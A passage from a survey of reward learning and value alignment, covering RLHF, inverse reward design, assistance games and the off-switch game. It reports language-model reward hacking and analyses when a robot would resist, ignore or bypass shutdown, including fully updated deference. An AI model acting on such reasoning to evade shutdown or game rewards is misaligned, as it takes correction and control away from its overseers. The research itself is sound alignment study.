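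The timing of the comparisons mattered more than their selection. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward network captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely. Choosing clips on which the networks disagreed was less valuable, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

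Christiano and colleagues motivate their work by noting that nobody knows how to write a reward function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. They say the same difficulty underlies concerns about misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by Stuart Russell and a 2016 paper on AI safety. Concern about advanced AI was therefore part of the motive for scaling the method up, though the method's main ingredients came from people who wanted better robots and agents.

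### From video clips to text

Several of the 2017 paper's authors helped apply its method to language models. Three of them, Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic, co-wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed learned rewards as a general approach to alignment. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon, Christiano, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written references. In 2022 an OpenAI team that included Christiano and Leike used comparisons to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

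In this version of RLHF, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, and a person judges which are better. A reward model, itself a language model, learns to give each answer a score. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same as before, except that it uses one score for the whole answer instead of a sum over the moments of a clip. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to write answers that score highly.

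Researchers dropped two parts of the robotics method when they moved to language models. One was the search for informative questions. Language model developers generally sampled several answers from a model and had labellers compare them, without working out which comparison would be most informative. The search mattered less for a company that could hire many labellers than for a home robot with one user of limited patience, and the 2017 results had given little reason to keep it.

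The standard language model recipe also dropped the distribution over rewards. Wilson and colleagues kept a distribution over policies, Sadigh and colleagues kept one over reward weights, and Christiano and colleagues used three networks as a crude substitute. The standard recipe fits a single reward model because an exact distribution over a huge network's parameters is out of reach and every extra copy needs more computing. A single model gives each answer one score, with no measure of how uncertain that score is. Training can then push the language model towards strange answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly.

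To limit this, developers subtract a penalty as the language model moves away from its starting point:

training reward = *r*(answer) − λ · log(π(answer) / π<sub>0</sub>(answer)).

Here π and π<sub>0</sub> are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the answer. If λ = 0.1 and the answer has become 100 times as probable, the penalty is 0.46. Dragan and Srinivasa's limit on exaggerated robot motion had a similar purpose.

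In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced a simpler alternative, direct preference optimization. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and the penalty for moving away from the original model, but combines them in a loss that ordinary supervised training can minimize.

By 2025, preferences were one training signal among several. DeepSeek's R1, released that January, learned mathematics and programming largely from answers that a program could check, while reward models trained on preferences covered helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference data is still useful in 2026 because no program can check whether a reply is tactful or a refusal is reasonable. Developers use language models to make many of the comparisons, which is cheaper than paying people. They publish too little about their leading models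 for outsiders to tell how much each signal contributes.

### What people judge in a clip

The sum of rewards in a clip is an odd measure of how good the clip looks. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a door ten steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the model used in 2017 predicts that people will be evenly split between them.

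Knox, Stone and others proposed a different measure in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They assume that people compare regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

| Clip | Total reward | Steps left after the clip | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the door | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| Away from the door | −2 | 12 | 4 |

When regret replaces reward, the predicted chance of preferring the first clip is 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or 98%. The idea resembles Knox and Stone's earlier assumption that a TAMER trainer considers an action's long-term effects.

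Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of preferences generated by the regret model identifies the set of optimal policies. In several common settings, preferences generated by the reward-sum model don't guarantee this. The regret model also described real people's preferences better and led to better learned behaviour. Knox and colleagues left tests with deep neural networks to later research.

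Regret is awkward to use because calculating it requires the best policy, which is what the program is trying to learn. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov, Sikchi et al., 2023) avoids this problem by working in the maximum entropy setting, where an action's advantage over typical behaviour is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. The program scores a clip by adding up these logarithms under its own policy, then adjusts the policy until the clips that people preferred score higher. The method does not fit a reward function or run reinforcement learning, and it applies to any Markov decision process (MDP).

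The choice between the two measures makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer. The two answers being compared start from the same prompt, so the best achievable reward is the same for each and cancels out. The choice matters when people compare parts of a longer task, as they do with robots and could do with language models that work through many steps.

### Rewards that fit for the wrong reason

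Comparisons can be ambiguous in the same way as the reach for the red cup on the left. Suppose someone always prefers trajectories in which a robot keeps a mug upright, but the upright trajectory is also the slower one in every pair. The robot may learn a reward for slowness instead of for keeping the mug upright, and so barely move while the coffee spills.

Tien, He and colleagues, including Dragan, studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and missing information about the state could each make it worse. Agents that optimised a wrong reward tended to end up in situations unlike those in the comparisons, and in those new situations the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low. How such errors arise during reward learning has since become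 a subject of its own.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) examines this problem in agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The paper gives a related example from the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. In the mug example, comparing a slow, tilted mug with a fast, upright one would expose the mistake about slowness. A program that chooses the most informative questions may therefore ask about that pair.

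## Inverse reward design, or treating a written reward as evidence

A handwritten reward function, like one inferred from comparisons, can produce good behavior for the wrong reason. The designer adjusts it until the robot behaves well in some situations, but this doesn't test what the reward implies anywhere else. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt paths. When the robot later comes across lava, it drives into it because her reward function has no penalty for lava.

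The reward Alice wrote is a proxy, which may differ from the reward she intended. Robots normally treat a proxy as the definition of their task, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating it as evidence of the intended reward. Alice would have changed the proxy if the robot had misbehaved on grass or dirt, so it is good evidence of what she wants there, but it is no evidence of what she wants on lava. Inverse reward design (IRD) means inferring the intended reward from the proxy and the environment the designer wrote it for.

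People interpret language in a similar way. If somebody says some of the apples are red, listeners conclude that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. A robot that uses IRD considers which intentions would have led Alice to choose this reward over the others she could have written.

The paper lists precedents for treating what people do as evidence about the reward, including inverse reinforcement learning, shared autonomy and the coactive learning of Jain and colleagues. The list cites Javdani and colleagues, so robotics research was an acknowledged source for this alignment paper, and Dragan was again a co-author. But the formal problem that IRD inverts came from reinforcement learning. In 2010 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which reward a designer should give an agent of limited ability, and found that it may differ from the designer's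 own measure of success. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that the designer had limited ability.

### The designer as a noisy chooser

The reward is again a weighted sum of features. Write *w*\* for the intended weights, *w̃* for the proxy's weights and *M̃* for the training environment. IRD assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by the intended reward:

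P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β · *w*\* · φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average total of each feature when a robot follows the proxy in *M̃*. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with whole reward functions as the options, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing among them. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's updated belief in any candidate weights *w*:

P(*w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β · *w* · φ̃) / *Z̃*(*w*).

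The normalising constant *Z̃*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, the robot would favour rewards that give high scores to everything. The constant is also the hard part to compute, because each term requires working out how a robot would behave under a different proxy, and there are usually far too many proxies to list.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a random sample of proxies, solves the planning problem for each, and adds up only those terms. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power β, which turns the problem into the maximum entropy IRL of Ziebart and colleagues. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the proxy, then infers the reward as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times, with a larger β representing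 more trust in the designer.

### Why averaging wastes the uncertainty

Suppose that before seeing the proxy, the robot thinks the intended weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +4. The training environment has no lava, so no proxy could have led a robot onto it. The lava weight therefore affects neither the exponential nor the normalising constant, and the three values stay equally likely. Now the robot reaches a place where a shortcut over one lava cell saves 3 compared with the detour.

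| Intended lava weight | Value of the shortcut, with the detour at 0 |
|---|---|
| −10 | −7 |
| 0 | 3 |
| +4 | 7 |
| Average | 1 |
| Worst case | −7 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava because the average reward for crossing is positive. It behaves like a robot that is certain the lava weight is −2, since any plan's expected reward equals its reward under the average weights. Reward uncertainty therefore doesn't affect the choices of a planner that only averages and cannot learn more.

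Tracking the uncertainty becomes useful if the robot can ask Alice for the weight. With her answer, it takes the shortcut when the weight is 0 or +4 and the detour when the weight is −10, for an average gain of (3 + 7 + 0) / 3 = 3.33. Without her answer, its expected gain is 1, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 2.33.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot had nobody to ask during the task, so they made it cautious. It draws sample weights *w*<sub>i</sub> from its belief and picks the trajectory ξ whose reward is highest under the least favourable sample:

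ξ\* = argmax<sub>ξ</sub> min<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> · φ(ξ).

In the example, the shortcut's worst case is −7 and the detour's is 0, so the robot takes the detour.

A weakness of this rule is that its choice depends on which route is set at zero, which is arbitrary. The table sets the detour at zero. If the shortcut is zero instead, the detour is worth 7, −3 or −7. Its worst case is then −7, so the same cautious robot, with the same beliefs, drives over the lava. An averaging planner would choose the same route either way.

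Worst-case planning therefore needs a sensible reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three. If the starting state counts as zero reward, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average features from training count as zero reward, it tries to behave as it would have in training. The third adjusts for the total reward available in the environment. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and the researchers expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

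They also found it much safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole trajectory. A limited set of samples may not include one that assigns a low reward to every type of terrain. Taking the minimum at each step lets the robot use one sample's reward for lava and another's for grass. This also makes the robot even more cautious, since it may be guarding against a combination of weights that no single sample contains.

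### Lavaland

The experiments used small grid maps. Apart from the target, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In four conditions, the researchers compared how often the IRD robot and a robot that took the proxy literally entered lava, measured as a share of runs.

The simplest case was about side effects, meaning harm from something the designer left out. The robot had a feature for lava, but nothing in training showed what its weight should be. The literal robot used whatever weight the proxy happened to contain. Any lava weight would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the IRD robot planned for the worst case.

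Another condition tested reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. A well-known example is a boat in a racing video game that circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. In Lavaland, two sensors each reported the type of terrain. They always agreed in training, but in the test, one reported lava as grass and the other reported it as the target. If the target is worth 1, training can't show whether to assign that 1 to one sensor's reading, to the other's, or half to each. A literal robot heads for the lava if its proxy relies on the sensor that reports lava as the target. The IRD robot gives weight to all three possibilities, so it prefers a target on which both sensors agree.

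Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that IRD reliably avoided the problem in both conditions. However, the proxies were random weights, not rewards that anyone had written. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that accepted *Inverse Reward Design*, called the formulation elegant but wanted to see it used on a real-world problem with a reward from a human.

The other two conditions removed the lava feature. Each cell instead produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. The designer intended a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but forgot that lava might exist. In one condition, a linear formula fitted to 1,000 samples of the three known terrains predicted these rewards from the 50 numbers. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

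With the linear formula, the IRD robot avoided lava about as well as in the simple conditions. It needed no concept of lava, because many formulas fitted the three known terrains equally well but disagreed about cells that looked like none of them. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had to give lava one of the three familiar labels, and it had a good chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target. The IRD robot also had more to infer, because its features no longer had a simple relation to the proxy.

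The results show that the inference can identify what a designer left unspecified, at least on small maps. They are weaker evidence for the cautious planning, because the only new terrain in the test was harmful, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would do well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be a better use of the uncertainty.

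They admit other limits too. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and the linear rewards in the paper may not include one. For example, if the robot described each terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no weighted sum of the three would capture what Alice wants. Inference requires solving many planning problems, which is slow in complex environments. The simple model of the designer treats errors as independent noise, whereas people may make the same mistake systematically. The researchers had not yet tested the model on people.

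### Getting more evidence from the designer

A robot can learn more if the designer writes several rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ellis Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, without worrying whether it suits the others. The robot combines these rewards, treating each as an observation of the same intended reward. If only one environment contains lava, the robot can learn from that environment's reward whether lava matters. The researchers found that this approach reduced the burden on designers and improved performance.

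Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, looked for more evidence within a single environment. In their example, Alice is adjusting an assistant that buys plane tickets. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty for stops, it picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks she has finished. The assistant never wrongly chose an overnight flight in training, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and it later buys one.

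Ordinary IRD can't fix this, because it learns only that the $7 flight was the best one available. The active version asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that are both wrong. Neither penalises stops. One would lead to buying the $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, which suggests that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

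Questions about inferior options can reveal much more in total. A designer who never makes mistakes can give only five different answers when she picks the best of five rewards. If she compares them two at a time, she can reveal her whole ranking, which is one of 120 possible orderings. The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain, a criterion Bıyık, Sadigh and others also adopted for comparing trajectories. It can also ask Alice to set the weights of one or a few features, perhaps with on-screen sliders, while it holds the rest fixed.

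Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on two tasks: choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and finding a comfortable place on a grid with 20 hot and cold objects. The program learned in one training environment and then planned in 100 new ones. A single large question was more informative than a single small one, but after as few as five questions, small random questions led to better plans than full IRD. Selecting the questions instead of asking them at random helped further. The program could also learn a reward in which features interact, although it asked only about simple weighted sums.

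In these tests the robot planned with its average reward, the approach that ignored uncertainty in the lava example. It worked well here because the program had already used its uncertainty to choose questions. But asking about reward functions doesn't help with lava. Mindermann and colleagues note that no answer can reveal the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment, and they suggest designing better training environments.

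### Prompts, tests and language models

Proxies remain a problem for language models. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) points out that developers treat user ratings as a proxy for helpfulness and passing tests as a proxy for working code. Rogero also finds that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways.

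In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in text versions of small grid environments that researchers built in 2017 to test AI safety. Each environment has a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. In one, based on the racing boat, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off the same arrow tile to collect reward instead of going round the track. The prompts did not state the objective, so the model may partly have misunderstood the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. A reasoning version of the same model scored 48.42 without that instruction. For smaller models, training on the visible reward widened the gap between the visible and hidden scores.

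Research on large models seems to have adopted IRD's premise more than its inference method. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as the proxy and the user's intent as the true reward. An agent can follow the prompt exactly and still violate requirements that the user took for granted. Under IRD, the agent would consider which intentions could have led to that prompt, but it would also need to know which situations the user had in mind. A prompt usually doesn't provide this information the way Alice's training map does.

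*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the worst-case planning but guards against a different set of rewards, those with a given correlation with the proxy, so it doesn't need a model of how the designer chose the proxy. The paper acknowledges that the robust policy will still perform poorly if badly chosen features leave the proxy with little or no correlation with the true reward.

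*The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which cites IRD, is closer to it in method. It uses Bayesian IRL to infer a distribution over the objectives a language model has learned, whereas IRD infers what the designer meant. It also identifies unfamiliar prompts for which the inferred objective can't be trusted, much as the IRD robot can recognise terrain that its reward doesn't cover. Using the refined reward in RLHF reduced toxic output about as much as the original alignment process did. *IR³* (2026) also uses a form of IRL on trained models, to detect and reduce reward hacking.

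### One model for many kinds of evidence

IRD treats writing a reward as a choice among possible rewards, so it fits reward-rational choice, the model in which Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of human behaviour as choices. The model needs a set of options and a mapping from each option to robot behaviour. The mapping is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories and can't directly score a sentence or a button press.

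| Feedback | Options | Robot behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | All trajectories the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | All pushes the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Proxy reward | All rewards the designer could have written | What a robot with that reward does in training |
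| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Stay still from now on, or carry on as planned |

Given both parts, the Boltzmann-rational formula gives the probability of each choice. The off switch shows why the options matter. A robot that takes a button press literally learns only that it must stop now. Jeon and colleagues, following an earlier paper on the off-switch game, include the option of doing nothing, so the robot can treat the press as a comparison between two trajectories.

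Suppose the robot from the lava example is about to cross a lava cell to reach a target worth 5, and Alice switches it off. Staying still is worth 0, while carrying on is worth −5, 5 or 9 if the lava weight is −10, 0 or +4, respectively. At β = 1, the chance that Alice would switch the robot off is 0.993, 0.007 or 0.0001 for those weights. Her decision gives the robot evidence about the weight that her written reward could not, and raises its belief in −10 from one third to 0.99. If the robot thinks Alice is less reliable and uses β = 0.2, its belief rises only to 0.64.

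The inference can be wrong if the robot assumes the wrong set of options. Alice might have switched the robot off because dinner was ready, and the robot would then have learned to avoid lava for no reason. Jeon and colleagues warn that a set of options that nobody states explicitly is easy to get wrong. But such a set also lets a robot learn from behaviour that wasn't meant as feedback. For example, if a carpet beside a paved path is clean, people have probably been avoiding it, and a robot could infer that it should too.

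The common form also makes evidence easy to combine. If the person's choices are independent given the reward, the robot multiplies their probabilities. The independence assumption failed in Li and colleagues' experiment with the grocery bag. A robot can also work out which kind of feedback to request. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most informative at the start and comparisons later, which supports the order Bıyık recommends.

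The type of feedback a person chooses is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to push it or give it an instruction, so the problem may be too serious for a small correction. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of feedback type a meta-choice and model it with the same formula.

Researchers still build on the framework. *Mavrl* (2026) trains a single reward model on several kinds of feedback, with a separate model of how people produce each kind, and estimates its uncertainty. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use reward-rational choice to study how a teacher who knows the true reward should convey it. They compare demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops by how many candidate rewards each rules out. Demonstrations rule out the most when there are only five pieces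 of feedback, because each one implies that the chosen behaviour is better than many alternatives. If feedback is unlimited, comparisons rule out the most, since they can rank any two trajectories.

Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. Feedback can only reveal preferences between trajectories that are possible there. Lava missing from the training map is an extreme case, but changing a map's layout can have a similar effect. Their program therefore chooses a small set of environments that together expose as many differences as possible, then chooses the feedback to give in each.

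They tested it on two sets of 50 grid maps, one with lava, and held back ten maps from each set. Rewards taught this way led to almost no loss on the unseen maps and did better than rewards taught with the same amount of randomly chosen feedback. With random feedback on the lava maps, emergency stops taught more than comparisons did. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered lava, whereas two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched it. The teacher was a program that knew the reward perfectly, so the results show how much well-chosen feedback could convey, and real people would probably convey less.

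## Assistance games, in which only the human knows the reward

Larian and colleagues' teacher was a program whose only task was to teach. People who work beside a robot usually have another goal, such as getting dinner made, and will teach the robot only if that helps them reach it. Assistance games model this situation as one in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed them in 2016 as a formal definition of the value alignment problem.

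"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" argues that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alone falls short in two ways. First, a robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning, infers the reward and adopts it will end up wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the person's reward the robot's permanent objective and letting the robot learn what that reward is. The second problem is harder to fix, because IRL assumes that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them. Watching somebody make coffee efficiently teaches the robot very little, while somebody who wanted help tomorrow would show it where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

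### A game with one secret

The game keeps the states, transition probabilities and discount factor of an MDP, but each player has their own set of actions. The reward R(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ) depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ, which represents what the person wants. Both players know the prior distribution of θ. Play goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't.
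2. Both players see the current state and choose an action.
3. The same reward counts for both players. Each sees the other's action, but the robot doesn't see the reward.
4. The world moves to a new state, and play returns to step 2.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The person may accept a worse result now because the robot will learn from it and help more later, whereas Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal MDPs treated the person as part of the environment. The shared reward makes it worthwhile for the human to teach and the robot to learn, so neither behavior has to be programmed in.

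In the paper's worked example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips if θ were above 0.5 and two staples if it were below. They would make one of each only at exactly 0.5, where all three choices are equally good. If θ is 0.49, the person makes two staples. A robot that uses IRL infers only that θ is below 0.5, so it acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples.

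| Person makes | Value | Robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02, the person gains about 4.1. One of each, followed by 50 more of each, is worth 51 whatever θ is. Two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ, and two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ). Starting with one of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. Making one of each also works as a signal to a robot that doesn't expect to be taught, because that robot infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and also makes 50 of each.

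Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. The reward on a grid map came from 3 or 10 features, each strongest at a known point and weaker further away. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random place and had to collect reward alone, using what it had inferred by maximum entropy IRL. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstrator chose the trajectory with the highest value of

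reward − η · (distance from the target features)².

The target features are the totals the robot would expect, on average, from somebody with the true θ, and η sets how much teaching matters relative to reward. In the paper's illustration, this demonstrator visited both good areas on the map.

Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the robot did significantly better after instructive demonstrations, whether there were 3 features or 10. Its regret was lowest when it assumed a moderately noisy human. It learned nothing if it assumed the human acted randomly. If it assumed perfect behaviour, many rewards would produce the same path, so the demonstrator could not show the robot which one was right. The human in these tests was a program that knew how the robot learned, so the results show how much teaching can achieve, but people may not teach this way.

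### Why the robot's belief is enough

Cooperative games with private information are usually much harder to solve than POMDPs. Each player may have to account for everything the other might have seen, and computing time can grow doubly exponentially. An assistance game is easier because the human's only private information is the reward parameter θ.

The game reduces to a problem for a single imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule to apply to the true θ, such as "two staples if θ is below 41/92, one of each up to 51/92, and otherwise two paperclips". The coordinator therefore faces an ordinary POMDP, whose hidden state is the state of the world together with θ. The coordinator and the robot have seen the same things, so they have the same belief about θ. The best move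 in a POMDP depends only on the current belief, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the state of the world and the robot's belief, not on how the robot reached that belief.

The number of possible rules is still a problem, because with three human actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator has 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. The argument also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly infeasible in reality.

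### The off-switch game

An AI system with no survival instinct can still have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve most goals once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduced the assistance game to a single decision to see whether the robot's uncertainty about the reward removes this incentive. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

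Suppose the robot's belief is that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Being off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational person | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a person who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

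Waiting for a rational person is worth 6 because they stop the action only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good. The argument matches a standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

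If the person makes mistakes at rate *e*, the robot expects 6 − 10*e* from waiting and 2 from acting, so waiting is better only if *e* is below 0.4. A robot that is certain the action is good expects 10(1 − *e*) from waiting and 10 from acting, so even a tiny error rate gives it a reason to bypass the person. Sometimes it should, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler shouldn't have an off switch.

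A constant error rate is crude, since people are more careful when more is at stake. With β = 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational person would make the wrong decision 0.7% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, but 38% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next-best option is

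σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(person overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. Waiting is therefore more attractive if the robot is unsure and the person responds to the action's value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the interruptions were random.

In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, especially when it had many possible actions, so more uncertainty isn't always better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a fine balance because a robot that is too unsure about the person's wishes defers too much to be efficient. The game also doesn't subtract any value for taking up the person's attention. In the numerical example, if each question reduced the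 value by more than 4, a robot that faced a rational person would do better to act without asking.

### Wrong models and fully updated robots

The proofs assume that the robot's model of what the person might want is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake in that model. In one example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, the code contains a sign error and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because both values are higher than 1.

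Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, so the faulty robot ignores the command. In 5% of cases it loses 50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, and the other 95% can contribute at most 1.9. The robot updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, but it has no uncertainty about the part of its model that is wrong.

Carey found that a hard-coded shutdown works better. The person recommends the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot ignores the recommendation, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can avoid the states in which the button works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can make even a correctly programmed robot shut down when it should be working. Carey argues that people need an off switch for when everything else has failed, so it should depend on one small, verified module and not on a flawless prior.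 An error in that module would also be dangerous, but engineers would have much less to check.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised a different objection, the problem of fully updated deference. The robot in the off-switch game can learn about the action only by letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then make the decision itself. In the numerical example, suppose the robot can find out whether the action is good by watching the person for a while, which reduces its reward by 0.5. Its expected reward is then 5.5 without giving up control, compared with 5 if it waits for a person who errs 10% of the time.

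Uncertainty makes a robot defer only about the questions it still has, and the robot can predict that it will run out of them and stop deferring. This is harmless if what the robot learns is true, because the person also does better, but dangerous if the robot's candidate rewards are all wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that explains the argument, describes an AI that is unsure only about which colour of paperclip people prefer. It would have a reason to find out the colour, but none to let people stop it from covering the universe with paperclips.

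The post also reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both 2016 papers, and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell argued that a rule for learning human values is progress even if it is difficult to write, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing a root. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule would be simpler than a complete description of human values, but said that this doesn't help with shutdown. He argued that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the AI would still do best, by its own standard, by extracting the information from people and then acting alone. Russell maintained that the AI would let itself be switched off, for the reasons given in the original paper.

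Much of the disagreement is about whether to plan for the robot's assumptions being right or wrong. If its prior includes what people want, and its model of how their behaviour reveals this is accurate, then a robot that stops deferring is serving them well. If either is wrong, the theorem gives no protection in the situation an off switch is meant for. Reward uncertainty can give a robot an incentive to defer while it still has a lot to learn from people, but the learning rule still has to be right.

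### When each side sees something the other cannot

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that a robot may have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete files. The person knows whether their computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which of the two versions the code it has obtained suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

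| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the person agrees. The expected value is therefore 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. This works better because old code is fairly safe on either computer, and the person can infer from being asked that the code is new.

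Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. Letting them exchange a limited number of messages can also make it defer less often, although this never lowers the value they can achieve together.

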